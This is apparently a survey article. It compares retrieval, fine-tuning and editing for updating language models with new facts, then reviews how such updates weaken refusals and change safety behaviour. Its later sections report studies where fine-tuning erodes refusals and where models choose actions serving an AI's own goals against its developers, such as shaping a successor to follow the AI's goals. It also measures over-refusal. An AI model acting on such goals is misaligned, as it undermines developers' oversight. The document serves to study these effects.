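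Ranking normally measures how well a passage matches the query, which has little to do with whether the passage is still true. Embeddings also represent dates poorly. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, therefore add a term for the date:

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · exp(−Δ/τ)

Δ is the number of days between the passage's date and the period in the question, or zero if the date falls within that period. They set α to 0.75 and τ to 180 days. Suppose, using invented similarities, a passage from the right period has a similarity of 0.80 and one from 360 days earlier has 0.90. The first scores 0.85 and the second about 0.71, so the passage from the right period ranks higher.

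The date term can also favour the wrong passage. One of their questions is who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. The answer is Elon Musk, who in their data had held the position since 8 June 2024. That record is 438 days old, so its date adds only 0.02 to its score. The date adds 0.22 for the record of Larry Ellison taking the position, which happened three weeks after the date in the question. The system can still answer correctly, but only if the model receives both records and identifies which one applied on 20 August.

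With retrieval, the input may contain both an old and a new answer, and the model may keep part of the old one, as Qwen3-4B sometimes did with revised medical guidelines. A model may also answer from its weights even when the input contradicts that answer. Tests on brand-new events reveal little about this problem, because the weights contain no older answer that could conflict with the document.

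### Questions about the day's news

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much retrieval helps with such events. Its program collects the past 24 hours of articles from news sites, then uses GPT-4.1 to write five multiple-choice questions about each article and filter out unclear ones. The edition of 22 March 2025 has 2,350 questions and cost about $4.21 to produce. Unlike the forecasts in Daily Oracle, these questions are about events that the articles already report, so a search can find the answers.

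The models answered first without documents, then with three passages found by BM25, and finally with the article that the question came from. BM25 is a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. These are the results for two model families, with the number of weights in each name:

| Model | No documents | Three passages from BM25 | Source article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.17% | 50.17% | 55.19% |
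| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.70% | 85.96% | 90.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.30% | 95.45% | 96.51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.55% | 47.49% | 55.06% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.85% | 87.83% | 91.57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.23% | 94.98% | 95.70% |

Retrieval narrowed the gap between the 3-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight Llama models from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points, and the gap between the two larger Qwen models from 14.6 to 9.5. But the smallest models fell further behind. Llama-3.2-1B trailed the 70-billion-weight model by 30.7 points without documents and by 47.5 with them.

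Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that models this small cannot understand the article well enough, but their results suggest that the multiple-choice format also lowered the scores. After reading the article, Llama-3.2-1B was right 74.72% of the time when it had to write a short answer and 55.06% of the time when it had to choose among four options, even though writing the answer should be harder.

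Without documents, Llama-3.3-70B scored 57.23% when it was given answer options but only 16.13% when it had to write its own answers. Some questions can also be answered from older knowledge. People who checked 200 questions from a later edition found that 92% were clear, but only 66% were both clear and about fresh information.

The search method made a large difference. With three passages retrieved from one day of news, Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.49% of questions correctly using BM25, a keyword search, but 77.66% using DPR, which compares embeddings. News questions contain names and other distinctive words that BM25 can match exactly, and DPR had been trained on a different kind of text. When the archive grew from one day to ten, accuracy fell to 91.15% with BM25 and 68.60% with DPR.

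BM25 placed the source article among its top three results for only 69.15% of the questions in the one-day archive. The model's accuracy was much higher, probably because several outlets covered the same story. Outside the news, a fact such as a change to a local bus timetable may appear on only one page. If the search misses that page, the model has no other source for it.

Few facts change over ten days of news, so these results mainly measure how well retrieval supplies missing information. Testing how well it replaces outdated information requires facts that have changed.

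### Editing single facts

ROME and MEMIT, two of the best-known knowledge-editing methods, both from 2022, treat certain matrices in the network as lookup tables. When a sentence mentions France, the network computes a vector, k, that represents France. Multiplying k by the matrix W gives another vector that carries facts about France towards the output.

To change who is president, ROME first finds a vector, v, that would make the new name the most likely answer. It then replaces W with a new matrix, Ŵ, such that:

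Ŵ · k = v

Many matrices satisfy this equation, so ROME picks the one that changes the results for other subjects least. MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. WISE, a later method intended for long series of edits, keeps the edited weights in a second memory beside the original ones.

Repeated edits can interfere with one another, and a method that gives each question one answer can't easily record when that answer was true. Liu and colleagues used WISE to add five records to a model, each stating who was the world's richest person on a different day in 2024. The model then named Elon Musk for all five dates, which was right for only two.

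*WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of long series of edits, using real changes to Wikidata. Liu and colleagues group it with benchmarks that mostly concern single facts and seldom require a model to put events in order. Their own benchmark is meant to fill that gap.

### Retrieval, fine-tuning and editing on the same facts

The benchmark contains 513 facts from January 2024 to October 2025, each consisting of a subject, a relation, an object and a date. They cover ten areas, including company leadership, sports transfers and natural disasters. Language models extracted the facts from Wikipedia and wrote most of the questions, which people then checked.

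There are 513 questions about a single date, one for each fact. Another 218 require several dated facts about one subject, such as everyone who was the world's richest person during 2024. A further 59 combine facts about different subjects. Liu and colleagues added 111 questions about events before 2024 to measure what each method damages.

Llama-3.1-8B, whose knowledge cutoff is December 2023, gave these results:

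| Method | Before 2024 | Single date, 2024–25 | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95% | 11.31% | 1.38% | 1.69% |
| ROME | 10.81% | 2.92% | 0.92% | 0.00% |
| MEMIT | 25.23% | 7.99% | 1.38% | 0.00% |
| WISE | 46.85% | 11.11% | 1.83% | 1.69% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.14% | 71.15% | 4.13% | 10.17% |
| Retrieval, one search | 10.81% | 80.31% | 39.91% | 16.95% |
| Retrieval, repeated searches | 6.31% | 64.52% | 47.25% | 32.20% |
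| Chronos | 50.45% | 92.40% | 63.76% | 61.02% |

Chronos is the researchers' own retrieval method, which uses the date term described above.

On questions about a single new fact, ordinary retrieval scored about nine points higher than LoRA fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT made the model worse at these questions than it was with no update, and they badly damaged its older knowledge. WISE did little harm but barely improved the model's answers.

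### Why retrieval failed on older facts

The model answered 51 of the 111 questions about events before 2024 when it had no documents, but only 12 with ordinary retrieval. The larger GPT-4o's score fell further, from 68 to 11.

Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so neither model had forgotten anything. The collection contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 came with four records from a decade later. The prompt also instructed the model to answer using only the retrieved facts.

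An experiment with Chronos supports this explanation. Chronos has the model write down relevant dated facts from its own memory before answering, and adds them to the retrieved ones. GPT-4o answered 63.96% of the older questions correctly with this step and 6.31% without it.

An operator can fix this failure by adding older documents or changing the prompt. The damage from fine-tuning is harder to undo because it is in the weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the number of correct answers about earlier events from 51 to 39. Some of that drop may come from changes in wording, since only exact matches with the reference answer counted as correct.

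### Questions that span several dates

The fine-tuned model answered 71.15% of the questions about single facts but only 4.13% of those that combined several. Gaps in its knowledge do not seem to explain such a large drop. If a question needed three facts and the model had an independent 71% chance of knowing each, it would know all three about 36% of the time. It had apparently learned to complete individual statements but not to gather them into a list. Exact matching also makes the combined questions harder, because an answer that leaves out one name is marked wrong.

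Retrieval scored 39.91% on these questions. Each search returned four facts, but the collection has five records of who was the world's richest person on various dates in 2024. Four of those records might still include all three people who held the position, but only if the search doesn't return records from 2025 instead.

Searching repeatedly raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy to 47.25% on questions about several dates and from 16.95% to 32.20% on questions about several subjects, but lowered it from 80.31% to 64.52% on questions about a single date. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku both improved on single-date questions when they could search again. The Llama model may have been less able to decide when to stop searching and which results to use.

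### How fair the comparison is

The conditions favoured retrieval because every answer about 2024 or 2025 came from a collection of only 513 short facts. The system didn't have to find those facts among millions of web pages, recognise a republished story, or extract a date from a long article. Its 80.31% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how accurate retrieval from the open web would be.

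It is less clear whether the conditions were fair to fine-tuning, because Liu and colleagues give the learning rate, rank and number of passes but do not describe the training text. If the text consisted of 513 bare statements, the model had little exposure to different wordings of each fact. Training on questions similar to the test would instead have given it an advantage that an ordinary update would not provide.

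The models were also old by the time of the study, with cutoffs between August and December 2023. The researchers fine-tuned and edited only Llama-3.1-8B. The results do not show how well a larger or more recent model would learn the same facts.

Chronos had several advantages over the other methods. Its final prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, while the prompts for ordinary retrieval allowed only the answer, without explanation. Chronos also made several calls to the model for each question. Even without its date-aware ranking, Chronos with GPT-4o scored 57.80% on questions about several dates, compared with 50.46% for ordinary retrieval. A fairer test would let every method reason for the same length of time.

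Most importantly, the comparison includes neither large-scale continual pretraining nor retraining from scratch. Training a rank-8 LoRA on a few hundred facts is very different from updating a model on billions of tokens, in which an important event may appear in thousands of articles. The results are good evidence against editing many dated facts with ROME or MEMIT, and they favour retrieval over a small fine-tuning run. They don't show how retrieval compares with the updates that Li and colleagues tested in TiC-LM.

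### What fine-tuning trains on

Earlier comparisons mostly used questions that depend on a single fact. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best known. According to Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, such work often found retrieval as good as fine-tuning or better when questions required outside knowledge. They repeated the comparison on questions that combine several pieces of information about events from 2024, and fine-tuning came out ahead:

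| Model | No update | Further pretraining | Retrieval | Fine-tuning on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Fine-tuning on questions beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points, but the training questions were unusually similar to the test questions. The researchers split descriptions of events into passages of 200 tokens. For each passage, DeepSeek-R1 wrote two questions for training and GPT-4 wrote two for testing. A passage that short contains only a few facts worth asking about, so the two sets of questions must often have covered the same facts.

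Some of the gain also came from learning the task. On an older set of eight-option science questions, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy in physics from 35.4% to 80.6%, even though those questions did not depend on recent events. A developer preparing a model for next month's questions cannot train it on near-copies of them.

Further pretraining on the articles themselves gained only 4 to 7 points. But the update was small, using LoRA on two of the matrices in each attention layer, which relates tokens to one another. The general settings also cut every training sequence to 300 tokens, while the articles came in chunks of 1,000. If that limit applied here, the model wasn't trained on most of each chunk.

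The wording and variety of the training text can greatly affect how much a model learns from it. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes learning from a small collection after pretraining as highly data-inefficient. His method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to write many new texts about how the people, places and ideas in the collection relate to one another. Continual pretraining on these texts raised the model's accuracy on questions about the collection from 39.49% to 56.22%, without any documents in its input.

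That gain of 16.7 points was over 80% of the gain from retrieval, which was therefore at most about 21 points. Combining the two methods worked better than retrieval alone. Much of the weakness of small updates may therefore come from training on text that states each fact in too few ways. But EntiGraph's main test used a fixed collection of articles and stories, so it did not test how well training on rewritten text replaces an old fact the model already knows.

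Retrieval can help even when a model has already trained on the documents. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and gave them five passages with each question. The passages came either from the models' own training text or from similar text withheld from training. In models with at least 728 million weights, passages from the training text improved the perplexity of the correct answer 72–92% as much as withheld passages did.

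None of this text was chosen for being recent, but the result suggests that an updated model would also benefit from retrieval. Training on a page does not guarantee that a model can use its contents when a question requires them.

### Search on fast-changing questions

Hu and colleagues tested current search systems on 144 questions that require reasoning about changing facts. The questions come from three existing collections, one of which consists of questions that experts had revised until leading models failed them. The table gives the share that six of their 13 models answered correctly:

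| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

Here search widened the gap between the strongest and weakest models, the opposite of what happened with the larger models in *OKBench*. GPT-5.4 led Qwen3-8B by 36.8 points without search and by 54.1 points with it. The models had to plan their own searches and combine what they found, whereas in *OKBench* the program did the searching and one passage usually contained the answer.

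Part of the difference may also come from the search tools. GPT-5.4 did considerably worse with outside search tools than with OpenAI's own, while Qwen3.8-27B did about equally well with two different tools.

To find out where the systems failed, the researchers first checked whether each one had found the pages it needed. They then gave the model only the correct pages and asked again. If it now answered correctly, they added the other search results back. If it then failed, those results had misled it. The two strongest systems failed most often at reasoning after the search, mainly because conflicting pages misled the models.

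A second experiment measured which kinds of page do the most harm. Take a question about who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. A page from before February 2024 may name two people tied on four wins, which was once correct. A newer page about Taylor Swift's record among artists is true but answers a narrower question. Hu and colleagues also gave old pages new dates and altered names in correct pages to create false ones. They kept the number of misleading pages and the length of the input roughly constant:

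| Pages in the input | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated and false pages as well, sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages, sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by only about 6 points. In earlier benchmarks of this kind, almost every misleading page was older than the correct one, so choosing the newest page was enough. That shortcut fails when a newer page concerns a slightly different question or an old story carries a new date.

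The models relied heavily on labels such as dates and website names. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, while leaving the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the website names of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Having a model check each page for relevance and reliability before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% on the set with false pages and visible sources. The same check lowered the accuracy of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

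The false pages are artificial and far more concentrated than in most real searches, so these figures do not estimate how often search misleads people in practice. With only 144 questions, a difference of 7 points is about ten answers. Even when given only correct pages, both models in the table got about 30% of the questions wrong, and more recent documents would not fix those errors.

Some of the benchmark's reference answers also went out of date. Of the errors the researchers found in the reference answers, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed, and another 10% because the cited page no longer supported the answer.

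### Paying once or paying for every question

Updating the weights costs a lot at once, while retrieval adds a smaller cost to every question. For a rough comparison, training on D tokens takes about 6 · N · D operations, and reading a token takes about 2 · N. If retrieval adds p tokens to each question, the two costs are equal after Q questions, where:

2 · N · p · Q = 6 · N · D

Q = 3 · D / p

The number of weights, N, cancels out. Yang, Song and colleagues inserted four chunks of up to 1,000 tokens each, so p is about 4,000. On that basis, the costs compare as follows:

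| Training run | Tokens processed | Questions before retrieval costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| One monthly update in TiC-LM's larger run | 1.95 billion | 1.5 million |
| Öncel and colleagues' usual update | 6 billion | 4.5 million |
| TiC-LM's retrained July 2024 model | 220 billion | 165 million |

A company that answers a few thousand questions a month would use far less computing on retrieval than on any of these updates. If a monthly update removed the need for retrieval, a service that answers tens of millions of questions a month could save as much computing within days as the update used.

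The estimate leaves out costs on both sides. An update also needs new post-training and testing, while retrieval needs a search service and an index that someone keeps current. Long inputs take more computing per token than short ones, and agentic search may read many pages for one question. If a search adds 40,000 tokens, the two costs become equal at a tenth as many questions. Hu and colleagues left the largest models out of their second experiment because testing each one could cost nearly $900, even though the test had only 144 questions in several versions.

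A larger index does not always help much. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, an index with one token per model weight typically gave 91% of the largest improvement they observed. However, the documents were general web text, and an index for rare or recent facts has to contain the particular page that answers the question.

The two methods also suit different kinds of information. A monthly update has to process its whole collection, including facts that nobody will ask about, and misses anything published after it. Retrieval needs extra processing only when someone asks a question, and it can use a page published an hour ago. But it repeats that processing every time someone asks about a well-known change, such as a new head of government, whereas an updated model could answer from its weights.

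## What updating does to refusals and other safety behaviour

Training a model on newer text or giving it retrieved documents can change which requests it refuses, even if the new material has nothing to do with safety. Much of an assistant's tendency to refuse comes from post-training, so the effect depends on where the new material enters. A developer can:

- train the finished assistant further
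- update the base model and then repeat the post-training
- train and post-train a new model from scratch
- leave the weights alone and add retrieved text to the input.

Most experiments on this question added a new task, subject or language to a model, not text from a later period.

### Refusals, harmful answers and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it answers harmfully, and many tests of it ask for something harmful directly, without any trick. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Researchers usually measure it with requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

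The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. If a model refuses 170 of 200 harmful requests, answers 20 harmfully and gives irrelevant replies to the other 10, its refusal rate is 85% and its attack success rate is 10%. Over-refusal matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two measures.

Some researchers count phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of a reply, while others have a second model judge whether the reply is harmful. Comparing results within one study is therefore more informative than comparing results from different studies.

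### Training a finished assistant on new text

Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, ran an early test on Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant that Meta had already post-trained. They trained it on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese with the ordinary next-token loss. They did not measure refusals, but used an automatic classifier to find toxic language in the model's output:

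| Version | Toxic output, English prompts | Toxic output, Chinese prompts | Chinese prompts answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.30% | 24.80% | 79.45% |
| Assistant before the update | 0.03% | 0.22% | 0.95% |
| Update of all weights | 0.05% | 5.74% | 83.50% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.03% | 0.79% | 28.85% |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0003 | 0.07% | 7.97% | 90.85% |

The full update raised toxic output for Chinese prompts to about a quarter of the base model's rate and barely changed the English figure. The score on an English truthfulness test fell from 44.6 to 40.2, most of the way back to the base model's 39.0. The score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose from 46.6% to 49.1%, so a developer who tested only the model's knowledge would have missed the decline in truthfulness.

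Part of the increase in toxic output may come from the switch from English to Chinese. Before the update, the assistant answered nearly all Chinese prompts in English, probably the main language of its safety training. The version trained with LoRA at the lower learning rate had low toxicity but still answered most Chinese prompts in English. The version trained at the higher rate learned to answer in Chinese and became more toxic than the fully updated model.

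Of the experiments on finished assistants, this one is closest in form to a web update, because it used ordinary text instead of question-and-answer pairs. But a new language is a much bigger change than another year of English web pages.

### Harmless tasks that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples of a new task can weaken a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on one of three harmless tasks, which were school mathematics, judging film reviews and writing Python code. After the mathematics task, the model gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests.

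One possible reason is that safety training is shallow. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier work which found that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, teaching a model to open with a refusal. Training on thousands of examples in which every reply begins by helping could reverse that. The film-review task did much less damage, perhaps because its answers are only labels.

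Alssum and colleagues treated the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting and tested methods designed to prevent it. Two of these methods keep a small store of safety examples, 5% as many as the task examples. Dark experience replay, or DER, stores each harmful prompt with its refusal and the raw scores that the safe model gave to every possible token. It then penalises any change in those scores:

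total loss = loss on new task + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here x is a stored example, z is the old scores, f(x) is the updated model's scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A-GEM instead constrains the direction of each training step. If g is the gradient on the new task and s the gradient on the stored safety examples, a negative value of g · s means that the step would raise the loss on the safety examples. A-GEM then replaces g with:

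g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) · s

For a model with two weights, suppose g is (−2, 3) and s is (1, 0). Then g · s is −2, and g′ is (0, 3). The step now changes only the second weight, which has no immediate effect on the safety examples.

The researchers also tested the LwF and EWC penalties. Their version of LwF compares the old and new models' internal representations of the task text. The results for harmless training data were as follows:

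| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Attack success after reviews | Attack success after code | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |

Both methods that used stored examples prevented nearly all of the damage but lowered the score on the mathematics task by two or three points. EWC did little to protect refusals during the mathematics training. After the coding task, the model trained with EWC solved only 8.5% of programming problems, compared with 20.7% after plain fine-tuning.

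Web crawls contain harmful pages, so protection that works only with clean data would be of limited use in an update. When Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the task examples harmful, plain fine-tuning led to attack success rates of 77% to 87%. The rates were 1.7% to 5.9% with DER and 6.8% to 16.6% with A-GEM. LwF also protected the model when a tenth of the examples were harmful, but its attack success rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the mathematics examples were.

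DER's protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. When a tenth of the mathematics examples were harmful, the DER model declined 14.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The LwF model declined 3.0%, and the plain fine-tuned model, which refused almost nothing, declined 1.3%.

These results may overstate both how much updating weakens safety behaviour and how much stored examples help. Commercial post-training is much more extensive than 10,000 examples, so it may be harder to undo. The stored examples also came from the same collection as the model's safety training data, which someone updating another developer's assistant usually can't access.

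### Losses over successive updates

Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned each model on only one task, whereas a model that stays in use for years may go through many updates. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and in a longer test added finance and science. Each subject had 5,000 examples. Their safety score is the average of the refusal rate, a truthfulness score, and 100 minus a measure of social bias:

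| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With plain LoRA, training on each of the first three subjects lowered the safety score more than training on the one before. The order of these three made little difference, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9. Mixing in safety data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

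SafeAnchor, the researchers' own method, uses gradients on 500 safety examples to find the combinations of weights that most affect safe replies. It then removes the part of each training step that would move the model along those directions:

g′ = g − V Vᵀ g

The columns of V are the protected directions, about eight per layer on average. A-GEM intervenes only when a step would worsen the model's performance on the stored examples, but SafeAnchor blocks movement both ways along the protected directions. It relaxes the rule in layers that matter less for safety, and recalculates the directions after each subject.

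This constraint alone raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4. Adding two safeguards brought it to 85.2. One penalises changes in the model's replies to safety examples. The other tests the model on 200 harmful prompts after each subject and retrains it briefly on safety data if its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% from the original. The full method lowered scores on the subject tests by 1.3 points. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it kept 93% of the original safety score, the same share as on Llama.

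The combined score makes it hard to tell how many refusals each method preserved. A starting score of 91.4 means the truthfulness part was at least 74.2, since neither of the other two parts can exceed 100. Li and Lee gave the same model 44.6 on a multiple-choice version of that test, so the two studies must have scored truthfulness very differently. The one clue about refusals themselves is that SafeAnchor's check triggered retraining only three times in 15, so after most subjects the refusal rate was still within 5% of the original.

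Mixing in safety data helped less in Guo and colleagues' study than replay did in Alssum and colleagues' study. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high and lacked Meta's original safety data. But both studies found that methods aimed at safety did better than general penalties such as EWC.

The repetition resembles a series of monthly updates, but the training material is different. Every example taught the model to answer a question, while most web pages do not show how an assistant behaves. It is unknown whether web text would weaken refusals faster or more slowly.

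### Why repeating post-training may give a different assistant

A developer can avoid training over the old refusals by updating the base model and then repeating the post-training, which trains the refusals again. But the same post-training data may not produce the same behaviour, because the effect of each training step depends on the model's current weights, and a different base model starts with different weights. The post-training data also covers only a small fraction of the prompts that users will write. For the rest, the model's replies depend on how it generalises, which depends partly on its pretraining.

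DPO does not correct for this. Its loss limits how far the model moves from a reference copy, but that copy is the new model just before DPO, so the loss does not compare the new assistant with the old one.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured how much the last text before post-training can matter. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. All the copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. A control model skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

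The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of harmful prompts:

| Last text before post-training | Refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning | Points lost during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 87.6% | 37.8 |
| Web pages | 89.5% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models looked almost the same and also had similar scores for general ability and following instructions. DPO then lowered refusal in all of them, because it rewarded helpful replies and did nothing to maintain refusals. But refusal fell about 8 points less in the model that had just trained on safety text than in the one trained on web pages.

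The difference also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both models learned the task equally well, but the web model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety model's by 6.1. Pythia-1B showed the same pattern. DPO changed the weights of the two models by nearly the same amount, so smaller weight changes don't explain why the safety model kept more of its refusals. The researchers did not find the mechanism.

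The model trained on web pages is the relevant one for someone planning an ordinary web update. Lu and colleagues took its text from FineWeb-Edu, the collection Öncel and colleagues used in their updates, but did not select the text by date. The extra web text made refusals slightly more durable.

The order of the text mattered more. When the researchers trained a model on safety text and then on 500 million tokens of web text, DPO reduced refusal by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points on the three sets of prompts. With the order reversed, the reductions were 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points. If a developer ends pretraining with safety text, a later update on web pages could cancel the benefit of that text. The developer would have to add safety text again at the end of each update.

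This effect may be smaller in models that have trained for longer. Safety text's benefit over web text was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled 1% of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point benefit varied so much between runs that it may be due to chance. Each monthly update in TiC-LM's larger run added between 0.4% and 0.9% to what the model had already processed, and Öncel and colleagues' usual update added about 0.15% to OLMo2-1B's training. If the effect depends on the update's share of training, both are large enough for the kind of text in an update to make some difference.

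Preserving refusals did not clearly make the model safer. The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and the two models' replies differed little, if at all, in harmfulness when scored by a separate classifier.

### Newer text about AI

A model's training text also describes how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether such descriptions affect what a model does when it acts as an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

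Their test does not measure refusals. It presents a situation and two possible actions, one of which serves the AI system's own goals against its developers' wishes. In one question, an assistant designing its successor can make the new model follow the developers' goals or its own. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching training documents | Questions without them |
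|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents were synthetic, with nearly 3,000 for each question in the first column. The good examples also helped on questions without matching documents, so the improvement was not just recall.

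The difference remained after the assistants went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When the prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the one trained on unaltered web text chose it 34% of the time.

In one version of the experiment, which closely resembles an update to a base model, the researchers continued pretraining a finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them good examples and half replayed from the previous stage. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many good examples throughout pretraining. This extra training lowered the updated model's average on seven general tests from 0.49 to 0.47, and its MMLU score from 0.53 to 0.47.

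The effect of the bad examples also depended on when they were added. A model trained on them throughout pretraining did better after post-training than the model trained on unaltered web text. When the researchers added them near the end, the harm persisted.

A newer web crawl probably contains more discussion of AI than an older one. If that text influences models as these results suggest, an ordinary update could change a model's answers without the developer intending it, though nobody in these studies tested this. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. They also tested models by having them choose between two written options, which shows what a model predicts an assistant would do, and the model may act differently when it has real tools.

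### Retraining with safer text

A model trained from scratch inherits none of the old assistant's refusals, so any refusals must come from the new training. However, the developer can change all of the pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on models with 1.7 billion weights.

They used automatic classifiers to score web pages for harmfulness, then had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to explain the risks and context. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into lessons about why the request is wrong. Every model then had instruction tuning that included safety examples, followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. After that last step, the attack success rates were:

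| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers and filtered output as well | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues found that removing harmful pages without replacing them made the model less safe. They suggest that a model never trained on such material does not learn how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues got better answers by removing text about AI, but adding good examples worked much better.

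Changes to the text alone brought the rate down to 20.0%. The lowest figure, 8.4%, also depends on filtering the model's replies as it writes them. The researchers placed a special marker throughout harmful passages during pretraining. When the model writes a reply, the system repeatedly discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker.

According to Maini and colleagues, the harmless fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's attack success rate but barely raised the rates of the models with safer pretraining. They also describe all the models' rates before this step as near zero, which does not fit well with a near-fourfold increase to 38.8%, because the standard model would have had to start at around 10%.

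They report that safer pretraining did not increase refusals of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although they mention a modest effect on over-refusal in the paper's introduction.

The experiment compares two kinds of pretraining text, so it does not show that retraining is safer than updating. Retraining on a newer but otherwise ordinary crawl would probably produce a model much like the standard one here. The experiment also does not show that safer text has to be present from the start. Maini and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the warning markers were used in pretraining and about 30% when they were used only in instruction tuning, but they did not try adding the safer text late in pretraining. Experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues suggest that late additions can help. For a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens,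 a late addition equal to 1% of that total would take 40 billion tokens.

A direct comparison would update one model on newer text, retrain another on the old and new text together, give both the same post-training, and measure refusals. None of these studies does that, so there is no good basis yet for choosing between updating and retraining on safety grounds.

### Retrieved documents and harmful answers

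Retrieval cannot remove a model's learned ability to refuse, but it can change whether the model refuses, because that depends on the whole input. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was safe.

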